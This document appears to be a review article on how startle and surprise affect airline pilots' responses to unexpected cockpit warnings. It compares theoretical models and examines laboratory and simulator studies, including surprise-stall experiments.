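# Startle, surprise and pilots' responses to unexpected automation warnings

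## Cockpit warnings, startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are reactions to sudden or unexpected events. Aviation researchers study them because airline pilots on real flights have sometimes responded to unexpected cockpit warnings late, wrongly or not at all, despite having trained for them. Such a warning may signal an approaching stall, a disconnected autopilot or a loss of reliable speed readings. Pilots memorise the first responses to these warnings and practise them in simulators. They return every year for about 16 hours of simulator training and 8 hours of theory, according to Landman (2019), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology on startle and surprise in pilots.

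The question matters more as flying gets safer. According to Landman, deaths per passenger-kilometre have fallen by a factor of 54 since 1970. Between 2008 and 2017, loss of control in flight killed more people on commercial jets than any other category of accident. In most of these accidents, the crew had some time to act after noticing the problem.

### The autopilot, the speed probes and the stall

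An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring ("pilot not flying" in older reports) checks that path and handles other tasks, such as the radio. In *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects the pilot monitoring to call out any departure from the planned path promptly, and to call for a recovery when the aeroplane needs one. So when a crew mishandles a warning, we usually need to explain both what one pilot did and why the other didn't stop it.

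For most of a flight, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrust sets the engine power. Both need the aeroplane's speed through the air, which is calculated using pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. An Airbus A330 has three of them, so its computers can reject one reading that disagrees with the other two. If two readings are wrong at the same time, the computers have no reliable speed. The autopilot then disconnects, with an alarm and a red light, and the pilot flying must fly the aeroplane by hand.

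Ice can block the probes that measure airspeed. The probes have heaters, but high in the atmosphere, generally above 30,000 feet, a storm cloud may hold so many ice crystals that they build up inside a tube faster than the heater can melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the displayed speed, although the aeroplane has not slowed down. On an A330 at 35,000 feet, a bad blockage can reduce the reading from 272 knots to 97. It usually clears within a minute or two. Pilots call this failure unreliable airspeed. They first hold the nose and engine power at settings that give safe flight, then get out the checklist. First actions like these, which pilots must perform from memory, are called memory items. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed, as part of a wider programme on preventing and recovering from loss of control.

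The handover from automation to pilots is part of the difficulty. Landman notes that the situations automation cannot manage tend to be unforeseen and complex, and that pilots may have to take over after a long period of watching instruments with little to do.

A stall is a loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, and it can happen with the engines running normally. Increasing this angle, called the angle of attack, increases lift up to a limit. Past that limit, the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing and lift falls. The angle of attack is measured against the oncoming air, not the horizon, so an aeroplane that is sinking fast can be deep in a stall with its nose level or even raised. The margin is small at cruising height, where an A330 at its normal cruising speed needs only about 1.5 degrees more angle of attack to set off the stall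 warning.

Depending on the aeroplane, the stall warning may be a recorded voice, a harsh sound or a motor that shakes the control column. The airframe may also shudder, which pilots call buffet. To recover, the pilot has to reduce the angle of attack, normally by lowering the nose, and accept some loss of height. This is awkward because it means pushing towards the ground in an aeroplane that may already be falling. The FAA guidance puts stall recovery before every other correction, including levelling the wings.

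### Two reactions that look like one

Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang, a flash or a jolt. *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck* (Rivera, Talone and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the startle reflex from the wider startle response. The reflex is a muscular reaction in which the eyes blink, the head ducks and the shoulders rise. It always begins within 100 milliseconds of the stimulus and lasts about 0.3 seconds when mild and 1 to 1.5 seconds when strong. The wider response includes a racing heart, a burst of emotion and a shift of attention towards the stimulus.

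In Landman's account, people then inspect the source of the shock, and if it proves harmless their arousal subsides. If it looks like a threat, a stress response continues and may grow, with adrenaline, faster breathing, wide pupils and sweating palms, and later the hormone cortisol. A person who already feels threatened, or who sees the threat at once, startles harder, an effect psychologists call fear-potentiated startle. Horror films use it by playing tense music before the shock. Drowsiness also strengthens the reflex, Rivera and colleagues report. The after-effects last well beyond the flinch, disrupting simple movements for a few seconds and mental arithmetic for up to a minute.

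Surprise is a person's reaction to an event that conflicts with their expectations and that they cannot immediately explain. It doesn't need a loud stimulus, or any stimulus, so a pilot can be surprised without being startled. Rivera and colleagues quote a pilot who looked at the collision-avoidance display for nearby aircraft and wrote, "To my surprise, it showed no targets."

Surprise is also slower than startle, because it involves thinking. Landman describes the physical response in surprise as orienting, or turning towards the unexpected event, and in startle as defensive. Heart rate and blood pressure can rise in both, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (2023), so a pilot's pulse is weak evidence of which reaction took place, and whether the pilot flinched is a better sign.

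Startle and surprise differ most in how long they can last. In one laboratory study that Rivera and colleagues cite, a surprising event interrupted 78% of participants in the middle of a continuous action, for about a second on average, which is no longer than a strong startle reflex. But the pause grows with the mismatch between what people expect and what happens, and it has no natural upper limit. People act on a frame, a working explanation of the situation that guides what they notice and do. They can adjust the frame after a small surprise, but a large one requires a new frame. This reframing, which is central to Landman's model of pilot performance, can take minutes or fail completely.

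Startle can occur without surprise. Rivera and colleagues describe an old experiment in which the psychologist Paul Ekman and colleagues told participants exactly when a blank pistol would be fired. The participants were no longer surprised, but they still startled, though less strongly.

Cockpit events can also cause mainly startle, mainly surprise, or both. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested 26 professional pilots in eight scenarios in a moving simulator. After each scenario, the pilots rated statements such as "It made me physically flinch" (for startle) and "I did not see it coming" (for surprise). A lightning strike, with a flash and a crack of thunder on a night when the weather report had mentioned storms, produced mainly startle. A main flight display that silently went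 black produced mainly surprise. Both ratings were fairly high when a simulated bird hit the sensor that measures angle of attack and set off a false stall warning, with an alarm and a shaking control column. The science news service Inside Science gives a sudden autopilot disconnection as another event that can cause both.

The pilots found the lightning more surprising than the researchers had intended, and across the eight scenarios the more surprising events also tended to be more startling, with a correlation of 0.82. The ratings were the pilots' own, made in a simulator where they knew that nothing could hurt them. Startle and surprise are distinct reactions, but a cockpit warning will often set off both, and it may be hard to say afterwards which one impaired the pilot's response. A borderline case is when a person suddenly realises that something is badly wrong, with no noise or jolt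 to prompt it. Landman considers it debatable whether this sudden alarm is a true startle or just a quick rise in stress.

People in aviation often say "startle" when they mean surprise. Rivera and colleagues found no sign of an intense stimulus in most of the incident reports in which pilots described themselves as startled. One pilot wrote "This startled me" about a captain who had reduced power on the left engine and turned back towards Atlanta without consulting anyone. By the definitions above, that is surprise. Official definitions also blur the distinction. The FAA describes startle as the reaction to a sudden, intense event "that violates a pilot's expectations", which would exclude the forecast lightning and Ekman's forewarned participants. It then defines surprise as a kind of event, although surprise is a reaction.

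Accident reports, and the people who cite them, often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably too. One example is Air France 447, the A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed probes. Rivera and colleagues cite the official investigation for the role of surprise, while Landman quotes the same investigation on the "startle effect". *Startle Reflex*, an article in the online safety reference SKYbrary, goes further and attributes the pilot's nose-up input to the reflex itself. A reflex might explain a first jerk at the controls, but it is over within about a second and a half, and the aeroplane flew on for more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

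Landman argues that if startle causes most of the harm, training might focus on relaxation or on exposing pilots to shocks until they react less, but if surprise causes most of it, pilots need help making sense of situations that seem inexplicable. Landman's project began under the title "Inducing startle response in flight crew", and its focus later moved to surprise.

### Late, wrong or absent

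Whatever reaction a warning triggers, safety depends on what the crew does next. Their response can be late, wrong or absent, and it helps to distinguish these failures. *Startle Effect Management*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes pilots who abandon well-learned procedures and freeze or over-react at the controls.

A late response is the right action taken after a delay, as when a pilot hears the stall warning, hesitates and then lowers the nose. The delay matters more the faster the situation is getting worse. An aeroplane in steady level flight with iced probes may come to no harm if the crew does very little for half a minute, but one that is close to a stall and still losing speed may need a response sooner. The startle reflex can plausibly delay a response by a second or so, and the stress that follows it perhaps by more.

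A pilot can respond very quickly and still do the wrong thing. They may pull the nose up at once, perform the correct steps in the wrong order, or follow the procedure for a different failure. They may also act before working out what has happened; EASA's *Managing the Startle and Surprise Effect* mentions premature actions alongside incorrect ones. Reaction time alone is therefore a misleading measure, because a pilot who pulls up within a second of a stall warning has reacted fast and made things worse.

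A missing response is the hardest to interpret. The pilot may have frozen, failed to take in the warning, or heard it clearly and judged it false. These look alike from outside, and in any of them the pilot may work hard at the controls throughout without ever beginning the recovery. Whether a response counts as missing also depends on when observation ends. A simulator run ends when the experimenter stops it, and an accident ends when the aeroplane hits the ground, so some missing responses might have been late ones given more time. Failures can also combine. A crew that raises the nose at a stall warning and never lowers it has both taken a wrong action and failed to recover.

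Several kinds of evidence help explain why this happens. Laboratory studies time reactions precisely, but they use pistol shots and simple tasks rather than an aircraft in trouble. Simulator experiments are the best test of cause because they can give the same emergency to pilots who expect it and to pilots who don't. Their weakness, as Landman points out, is that participants are prepared for something to happen and know the danger isn't real. Flight recorders capture what a crew did and said, often to the second, though investigators must infer what the pilots were thinking. Pilots' voluntary reports cover many flights that ended safely and help identify what surprises pilots, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. Training trials can show whether a remedy changes what pilots do, at least in the simulator.

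## How startle and surprise impair thinking: models and measurements

Research on pilots draws mainly on two accounts of how an unexpected warning disrupts thinking. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) focus on the frame a pilot uses to interpret events, and on what happens when it stops fitting. Wayne Martin and colleagues (2015) focus on fear. The accounts overlap but attribute the impairment to different causes, and laboratory and simulator measurements can test part of the difference.

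### Losing the frame

Landman's model begins with a cycle that runs on every flight. A pilot perceives something, appraises it (works out what it means and whether it matters), forms a view of the situation, then selects and carries out an action. The action changes the situation, giving the pilot something new to perceive. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, trace the cycle to work on perception from the 1970s. They describe the whole model as a synthesis of existing theories of sensemaking, surprise and stress.

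The active frame guides each step of the cycle. Landman, Groen and colleagues explain in *Keep Calm and Reframe* (2022) that it comes with a set of expectations, rules and responses. It also yields predictions, such as that in normal cruise the speed should hold steady and the engines should sound as they did a minute ago. Pilots keep testing these predictions, mostly without noticing, and each one that comes true strengthens the frame.

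Appraisal can be fast or slow. Fast appraisal is automatic, and startle follows when a pilot reflexively takes a stimulus for a threat. Surprise occurs when the evidence departs from the frame's predictions by more than a certain threshold. The pilot then needs slow appraisal, which takes effort, and has to reframe by gathering more information, comparing it with frames learnt from experience, and settling on one that fits. A loud bang with an obvious cause may involve only fast appraisal, and a puzzling reading may involve only slow appraisal.

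Surprise, like startle, can cause stress, because the pilot has a new problem and has just discovered that their understanding of the situation is inadequate for solving it. Stress mobilises effort against a threat, but it also weakens the deliberate control of attention that reframing depends on. The loudest or brightest signals then draw the pilot's attention away from what they meant to check. Stress also shifts judgement from analysis towards intuition, so a pilot may adopt a frame that fits only partly but comes to mind easily because of a recent experience.

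As a result, the pilot may keep a wrong frame. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (2024), describe how attention narrows to evidence that might confirm the frame, when the pilot should be looking more widely. Or the pilot may abandon the old frame without finding a new one, and then react to one thing at a time, act haphazardly or freeze. Information that fits no frame adds to the stress, which makes reframing even harder. Landman and colleagues call this downward spiral a "brain stall".

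Suppose an airliner is cruising at night on autopilot. The autothrust has disconnected without either pilot noticing, and the autopilot is gradually raising the nose to hold height as the speed falls. Both pilots' frame is "routine cruise". Then the stall warning sounds and the control column shakes. The pilot flying flinches within a fraction of a second. A stall warning does not fit this frame, so the mismatch is far above the threshold and surprise follows. The pilot now has at least two candidate frames. If the warning is false, the speed and nose angle should look normal. If the wing is close to a stall, the speed should be low and the nose higher than usual. A pilot who checks both can see that the stall frame fits, lower the nose and hear the warning stop, which confirms the choice. This might take a few seconds.

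Under heavy stress, reframing can go wrong at any stage. The noise of the warning may hold the pilot's attention so firmly that they never check the speed. If they dealt with a false warning in the simulator last month, "false warning" may come to mind first, and it partly fits because the flight had seemed normal until then. Or they may notice only that the aeroplane has begun to sink, and pull the nose up, which is reasonable in an ordinary loss of height but wrong near a stall. The aeroplane then shudders and sinks faster. Neither "routine cruise" nor "false warning" explains this, so the pilot has to try to reframe again, now in a worse situation.

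A memory item avoids some of these problems because the pilot can lower the nose on hearing a stall warning without first understanding it. But the pilot has to assume the warning is correct, and some stall warnings are false.

The model is useful because it can account for pilots who act too fast, too late or not at all, but this breadth also makes it hard to disprove. After an accident, it is usually possible to think of a frame that would explain what the crew did. To test the model properly, researchers would need to vary surprise and stress separately and find out what the pilots believed at the time.

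### Startle in the presence of a threat

Martin, Murray and colleagues treat threat as central to startle in *Fear-Potentiated Startle* (2015). In their account, which Diarra and colleagues summarise, a signal from any of the senses travels very quickly to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. A rough appraisal there triggers the reflex through the brainstem, and the first facial muscles move about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus. The signal also goes to the cortex, but fuller processing there takes around 500 milliseconds, so the body reacts before the person has had time to assess the danger.

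If the fuller assessment confirms the danger, stress continues as long as the threat does, and in fear-potentiated startle the threat has also strengthened the first reaction. Martin and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (2016), give an aircraft emergency as an example of a persistent threat. In the laboratory, a pistol shot is over by the time a participant has identified it, but a genuine stall warning signals a danger that lasts until someone deals with it.

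The same group had earlier linked severe startle to freezing and denial in *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013), which drew on interviews with Australian airline pilots, a simulator experiment, a literature review and selected reports of accidents and serious incidents. Such reports can illustrate freezing, but they can't establish that fear caused it, since a pilot who does nothing may be confused instead.

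The accounts make different predictions when an event is confusing or dangerous but not both. Landman's account predicts that a silent, baffling but harmless failure will slow a pilot down, while Martin's predicts little effect. If the event is frightening but has an obvious cause, Martin's account predicts impaired thinking. On Landman's account, the pilot has nothing to reframe and should recover once the shock and its stress have passed.

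The two accounts also differ on timing. Impairment from fear should be worst near the start and ease as the threat recedes, whereas impairment from a lost frame should last until the pilot finds a new one and may get worse as contradictory evidence accumulates. Most accidents combine danger with confusion, so both accounts predict poor performance and the accidents give little help in choosing between them.

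### Recovery after a loud noise

The recovery times that aviation writers quote mostly come from experiments from the 1960s to the 1980s, several of them by Thackray, who studied startle for the FAA. In one, Thackray and Touchstone (1983) used a simulated air traffic control radar to compare the effects of a startling noise with those of a quieter one that seemed to produce only surprise. The startled participants responded more slowly, their hearts beat faster and they made more errors on a task that required a series of quick reactions. Thackray concluded that simple physical responses recover in 1 to 3 seconds, but an emotionally arousing shock can disrupt information processing for 30 to 60 seconds.

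Other experiments from the period give similar figures. Diarra and colleagues cite one by Vlasak (1969), in which an unexpected 100-decibel sound impaired continuous mental subtraction for the first 30 seconds. In another, Woodhead (1969) played a recorded sonic bang to 108 Royal Navy ratings who were matching symbols, and they performed worse for 17 to 31 seconds. People recover sooner on steering-type tasks. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025) puts the impairment in tracking a moving target at about 2 seconds, with a return to normal within 10 seconds.

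These figures measure how long performance was disrupted. Discussions of accidents often confuse this disruption with the startle reflex, which is much shorter, and with stress, which has no fixed duration. The participants could still do their tasks, but less well than usual. A pilot who is still making poor decisions two minutes after a warning is past all of these recovery times, so stress or a wrong frame is a more likely explanation.

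Laboratory noises are also harmless. In *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses* (2022), Sehlström and colleagues repeat Thackray's argument that harmless and threatening startles work by the same mechanisms, so laboratory experiments produce the same kind of effect, but smaller. This is plausible for the reflex but less certain for the stress that follows, which in Martin's account depends on a threat that is absent in the laboratory.

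Recent experiments have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues list a 2024 study by Deniel and colleagues among those that found startle briefly impaired thinking. A later study from the same laboratory found the opposite. In *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) gave 34 participants, mostly students, a sum every three seconds, such as 80 minus 35. In the easy version, participants compared the answer with 50. In the hard version, they said whether it matched the answer from two sums earlier. The researchers had not told participants to expect sounds, but occasionally played either a soft beep or a 95-decibel noise (white noise or a metal bar hitting the floor).

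The researchers scored efficiency, meaning accuracy divided by response time, over the three sums after each sound. They expected startle to lower efficiency. It made no significant difference in the easy version, and in the hard version participants were more efficient after the loud noises than after the beep, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54). Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the noises acted as a moderate stressor and that participants responded by trying harder. Brain measurements gave weak support for this explanation.

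There are several reasons not to apply this result to a cockpit. About a third of the participants did not visibly startle at any of the sounds. Each person heard six loud noises in 25 minutes, so only the first may have been much of a threat. The study compared the loud noise with a beep, so it doesn't show that people did better after the noise than they would have in silence. Averaging over three sums, or about nine seconds, could hide a disruption that lasted only one or two seconds. In the hard version, participants with more anxious personalities tended to be less efficient after the loud noises (a correlation of −0.38). This fits Martin's account, though the sample was too small to settle it.

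Duchevet and colleagues (2025) tried to separate startle from surprise in an experiment with 45 participants. The participants worked on a computer task with some of the demands of flying: tracking a target, watching gauges, managing fuel-like resources and answering radio calls. One group heard a 100-decibel noise. They knew it might come, but not when. For another group, light and dark on the display suddenly swapped and stayed that way. A third group got both at once. The noise worsened performance on the radio calls, raised heart rate and narrowed attention. The altered display made people sweat more but didn't impair their performance. The two together did no more measurable harm than the noise alone.

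Sharma and colleagues, who reused data from this experiment and had Duchevet as a co-author, attribute the effect on performance mainly to surprise. In the original report, and in Chen and colleagues' account of it, the effect came mainly from startle. In any case, the participants were not pilots, and although the altered display was a nuisance, they could continue the same task in the same way without working out what was wrong.

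### Twenty-six pilots and a spoken-number task

The experiment by Chen and colleagues was closer to real flying. Its 26 pilots had between 280 and 25,500 hours of flying experience, averaging about 8,600. Each flew alone in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, in circuits at 1,000 feet around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Six of the eight scenarios contained something abnormal, and the order of the scenarios varied.

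To measure how fast the pilots were processing information, the researchers gave them a second task. A voice in the headset read out a digit every 2.5 seconds, and the pilot clicked a button on the controls once for an odd number and twice for an even one. The digits began 5 to 15 seconds before each event and continued for 28 seconds after it. In four scenarios, the researchers also ran the task when nothing happened, so that the voice didn't always mean trouble was coming. They told the pilots to put flying first. A pilot whose mind is busy with a startling event or a puzzle should have less capacity left for the digits. The researchers subtracted each pilot's response time on the runway from their response time after the event.

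The pilots' ratings came from two questionnaires, the Startle Inventory and the Surprise Inventory. In a doctoral dissertation, Chen (2025) describes developing them because the field had no systematic way to measure either reaction. The Startle Inventory has six statements, covering being startled, flinching, a pounding heart, fear or anger, shock, and immediate stress or frustration. The Surprise Inventory has five, all about whether the pilot expected the event. Pilots rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the average rating.

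The table gives the average results, ordered by how much the event slowed the pilots.

| Event | Pilot had to correct the flight path | Startle (1–5) | Surprise (1–5) | Slowing (seconds) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure after take-off | Yes | 2.76 | 4.01 | 0.46 | −30.0 |
| Flap stuck on one wing | Yes | 2.63 | 4.22 | 0.33 | −12.7 |
| Cargo slides towards the tail | Yes | 2.58 | 4.09 | 0.33 | −13.1 |
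| False stall warning | No | 2.85 | 4.32 | 0.29 | −9.6 |
| Main display goes black | No | 2.07 | 3.94 | 0.17 | −2.3 |
| Normal take-off | No | 1.17 | 1.91 | 0.13 | −1.9 |
| Lightning strike | No | 3.28 | 3.44 | 0.12 | −5.4 |
| Normal landing | No | 1.29 | 1.82 | 0.09 | −1.9 |

The lightning strike was the most startling of the six abnormal events, but it slowed the pilots least. Having to fly the aeroplane out of trouble slowed them most. So a simple comparison of events doesn't support the idea that startle causes the delay.

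The main analysis estimates the effects of startle and surprise together, while allowing for the typical effect of each scenario and for some pilots being slower than others. In effect, it compares pilots who found the same event more or less startling. Pilots were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on the startle scale (standard error 17, p = 0.005, effect size 0.36) and 2 milliseconds slower for each extra point of surprise (standard error 12, p = 0.89, effect size 0.01). Neither rating had a significant relationship with accuracy.

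The effect of startle on response time is small, though the statistical evidence for it is fairly solid. The least and most startling events in the table differ by about two points, which corresponds to only a tenth of a second. After allowing for both ratings, the engine failure added 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, about five times as much as one point of startle. Startle accounts for less than 3% of the variation in response time that remains after allowing for pilot and scenario.

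A delay of a tenth of a second on a number task does not explain why a pilot mishandles a stall, but the response times include only correct answers and so leave out the worst moments. In two runs, one with the engine failure and one with the sliding cargo, the pilot gave too few correct answers for the researchers to calculate a response time.

Within each run, the slowing peaked at the first digit after every abnormal event, and fewer pilots gave a valid answer to that digit. The slowing subsided quickly after the lightning strike and the display failure, but lasted through the whole 28 seconds in the three events that required the pilot to regain control. The false stall warning also had a lasting effect, although the aeroplane was flying normally. Chen and colleagues suggest that the persistent noise may have been responsible. The pilots may also have spent that time deciding whether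 to believe the warning, as Landman's model would predict, but the results are consistent with both explanations.

Surprise seems more important than startle when the scenarios are compared. Pilots slowed down more in the more surprising scenarios, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation for startle was 0.53 and was not significant. But there are only eight scenarios, and the three that required active flying all scored above 4 for surprise, so the correlation with surprise may just reflect the extra work.

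Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less, with a correlation of about −0.60. Chen and colleagues think practice may leave pilots with more spare capacity in an emergency. In this group, though, flying hours and age were almost perfectly correlated.

#### What the ratings measure

Two of the six statements used to rate startle concern fear or anger and stress or frustration, and Chen and colleagues intended the scale to capture startle strong enough to matter in operations, not a passing reflex. A high score may therefore mean that the pilot flinched, was frightened or was under stress. The finding is better evidence that slower thinking accompanies a bad reaction as a whole than that the startle reflex causes it.

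The ratings also came after the event. A pilot who had struggled with the digits might have felt more stressed as a result, or might have remembered the event as more of a shock than it was. The ratings could therefore reflect a cause of the difficulty, an effect of it, or both.

Physiological signals might avoid some of these problems. Noordewier, Scheepers and colleagues, in *On the physiology of interruption after unexpectedness*, found that surprise lowered heart rate in four laboratory experiments, whereas startle usually raises it. Sharma and colleagues trained software to distinguish startle from surprise using heart, skin, blood-flow and breathing signals from Duchevet's experiment, and it was up to 85.7% accurate. But they had only 17 recordings of each, and every startle came from a noise and every surprise from an altered display. The software may have learnt to distinguish those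 two situations, which is easier than recognising startle and surprise in a cockpit.

#### Whether the surprises were surprising enough

Most of the events scored around 4 out of 5 for surprise, so the pilots clearly didn't expect them. But an unexpected event can still be easy to understand. When a screen goes black, for example, a pilot can see at once that it has failed and that the backup is working. The Surprise Inventory covers whether pilots expected the event, but not how long they took to make sense of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their events may not have been complex enough to require much reframing. Their null result is therefore evidence against the idea that unexpectedness alone slows thinking, but it provides little evidence about situations that remain confusing.

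Another limitation is that the participants flew alone. On an airliner, a second pilot might catch a mistake or take over the radio while the first recovers, but might also add to the first pilot's workload by talking or proposing a wrong explanation. The number task could not measure any of these effects.

### What the results mean for the two models

These experiments are reasonably consistent with Martin's account. Pilots who reported a stronger startle processed information more slowly, and the noise in Duchevet's experiment impaired performance, while the altered display did not. The quick recovery after the lightning strike also fits the account, since the pilots could soon tell that the strike had done no harm. Schwartz's participants improved, but they were probably not very frightened. The claim that matters most for accidents is that real fear makes the impairment much larger and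 longer, but this remains an extrapolation because no one in these experiments was in danger.

Landman's model has partial support. Startle and surprise had different effects, as separate routes would imply, and the lasting disruption after the false stall warning is at least suggestive. The model's central claim, that stress prevents people from replacing a frame that no longer fits, was not tested. Sorting odd numbers from even ones requires no reframing, and neither Duchevet nor Chen recorded what participants thought was happening. A proper test would give some pilots a puzzling failure and others an obvious one, add a convincing threat for half of each group, and ask every pilot to explain what was happening as events unfolded.

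The threat would be hard to reproduce in a simulator. In an earlier simulator study that Landman and colleagues describe, pilots rated a surprising stall as more mentally demanding than an announced one, as the model predicts, but no more stressful.

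## Flight-simulator tests of unannounced emergencies

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots into the same stall twice, once with notice and once without, and checked which recovery steps they carried out. The pilots found the surprise stall demanding but not stressful. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with engine failures, wind shear (an abrupt change in the wind) and a false fire alarm. The announced emergency shows what a pilot can do when ready for it, so if the same pilot does worse without notice, lack of skill can't be the whole explanation.

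### The same stall with and without notice

The pilots had an average of about 7,000 flying hours, mostly on the A330, the Boeing 737 and the Embraer 190. Each flew alone in Desdemona, a moving simulator at Soesterberg in the Netherlands, in a cockpit modelled on a 737. The simulator's software reproduced how an airliner behaves beyond the stall, when the airframe shudders, the controls become less effective and one wing may drop.

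Landman and colleagues first taught the pilots the FAA's stall recovery steps. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and the autothrottle (Boeing's term for autothrust), lowers the nose until the signs of a stall stop, levels the wings, adds power as needed and returns to the planned path. To help lower the nose, the pilot can use the trim, a control that holds the nose up or down without constant pressure on the column. Shortly before the test, each of the 20 pilots practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. They repeated the last recovery until they could push the nose down fast and hard enough to avoid setting off the column's shaker, which took two or three attempts on average.

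The pilots did not know when the test began. The researchers had told them that the second half of the session would be about illusions of movement, and that they would judge how realistically the simulator produced them. In the surprise condition, the pilot flew straight and level towards an airfield, expecting to start a climb there and notice any false sense of pitch. Just before the airfield, the experimenter asked for a rating on a motion-sickness scale beside the throttles, and the stall began while the pilot was looking down at it. In the announced condition, the pilot knew that a stall would come at a river about three minutes ahead.

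The surprise and announced stalls were identical. A simulated tailwind reduced the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, the simulator silently trimmed the nose up, and one wing stalled before the other. Some pilots faced the surprise stall first and others the announced one, but the order made no significant difference.

The table gives the number of pilots, out of 20, who carried out each step to the researchers' standard.

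| Recovery step | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle at least 2 seconds before moving the column or pedals | 11 | 6 |
| Start by lowering the nose, with no strong roll or rudder input within 2 seconds | 16 | 6 |
| Push down within 2 seconds of the column shaking, and avoid setting off the shaker again | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

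All four differences were statistically significant. The largest was in the most important step, lowering the nose first, which ten fewer pilots did when surprised. No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised. Six met the same number, six met one fewer, three met two fewer and five met three fewer.

A pilot could fail a criterion by doing a step late or in the wrong order, without leaving it out. One pilot who met all four criteria in the announced stall also pushed the nose fully down in the surprise stall, but about six seconds after the tailwind began and while turning the controls hard to level the wings. Another levelled the wings first, then lowered the nose, then pulled up too early and set off the shaker a second time. By contrast, 17 of the 20 pilots never used the trim in the surprise stall. But the FAA asks for trim only "as needed", and 11 pilots also did not use it in the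 announced stall.

On average, the pilots first moved a control 2.0 seconds after the tailwind began in the announced stall and 4.1 seconds after it began in the surprise stall. They lost about 1,500 feet with notice and 1,700 feet without. In both stalls, they stopped the descent about 22 seconds after they started to respond. Surprise made the recoveries less tidy, but every pilot recovered and none came close to the aeroplane's limits.

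Landman and colleagues warn that the distraction probably affected these times. A pilot reading a sickness scale will notice a falling airspeed later than one waiting for it, whether or not the pilot is surprised. In *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, a master's thesis from the University of Otago in New Zealand, Kinney (2018) argues that distraction could explain the errors equally as well as surprise could. It could even explain some of the errors in sequence, since a pilot who looks up two seconds late may find one wing already dropping and be tempted to level it first. The pilots thought the distraction was realistic, so the experiment is a fair imitation of a busy cockpit, although the distraction makes it a less precise test of surprise.

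The pilots' comments afterwards fit the idea of a lost frame. One reported having a different "mental image" of the task and said they "had to switch". But the pilots rated their confusion at only 3.5 out of 10 after the surprise stall and 2.8 after the announced one, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Most seem to have known fairly quickly what to do in the surprise stall, but to have done it less well than in the announced one.

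Even when warned in advance, between 4 and 11 pilots failed each criterion. Landman and colleagues had time for only a short practice session, and they acknowledge that fully proficient pilots might handle surprise better.

### Emergencies that don't follow the training script

An earlier experiment suggests that training pilots to proficiency doesn't ensure that they will respond correctly to an unexpected stall. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) mainly compared software for simulating full stalls in a Boeing 737-800, but it also included a surprise stall. By Kinney's account, 73% of the pilots used the correct procedure at the first attempt in both a high and a low practice stall, and instructors then trained everyone to proficiency. Later, the pilots flew an approach that they expected to break off at 480 feet. At 2,100 feet, a strong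 tailwind stalled the aeroplane, and only 22% of the pilots applied the correct procedure.

The fall from 73% to 22% is striking, especially as the pilots had improved in between. But as Landman and colleagues point out, the pilots never flew the same approach with a stall they knew about, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to surprise. A stall during an approach might have been harder anyway, because the pilots had other tasks to manage.

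Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether routine training prepares pilots for emergencies that look different from the practised version. In an experiment published in 2013, they put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a 747 simulator. Each pilot faced a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, in both a familiar and an unfamiliar form.

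All 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency in its familiar form, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's press release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). In the unfamiliar forms, they often struggled or made critical errors. Landman and colleagues report that the pilots also took longer to respond. Kinney adds that responses varied much more from pilot to pilot, and that some pilots could not tell what kind of emergency they were in.

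Casner blames predictable drills, in which people know "exactly what's coming and when". Geven argues more specifically that such drills never give pilots practice in recognising an emergency in its different forms. Both explanations are closer to Landman's account than to Martin's, because the pilots' difficulty began with working out what was wrong. But the unfamiliar versions changed how the emergency looked as well as when it happened, and an unfamiliar stall might be hard to recognise even for a pilot who had been told to expect trouble. The researchers also did not report whether the pilots were surprised.

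Kinney also objects that the researchers told the pilots they weren't assessing personal skill, which may have made them try less hard. Another objection is that the pilot in the other seat was working for the researchers and acted only when asked, whereas real crews solve problems together. Neither objection explains why the same pilots did so well in the familiar versions. Still, a partner who doesn't volunteer help is a greater handicap when a pilot doesn't understand what is happening, so this arrangement may have made the difference between versions look larger.

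Surprise may not affect all three emergencies equally. Airline crews discuss a possible engine failure before every take-off, so they already have the right frame in mind even if the failure is a shock. They have much less reason to think about a stall before an ordinary approach. Wind shear can be harder to identify than either, because its first sign may be a change in airspeed that looks like ordinary turbulence. Combining the three into a single result for "unexpected events" could therefore hide a large effect in one emergency and almost none in another.

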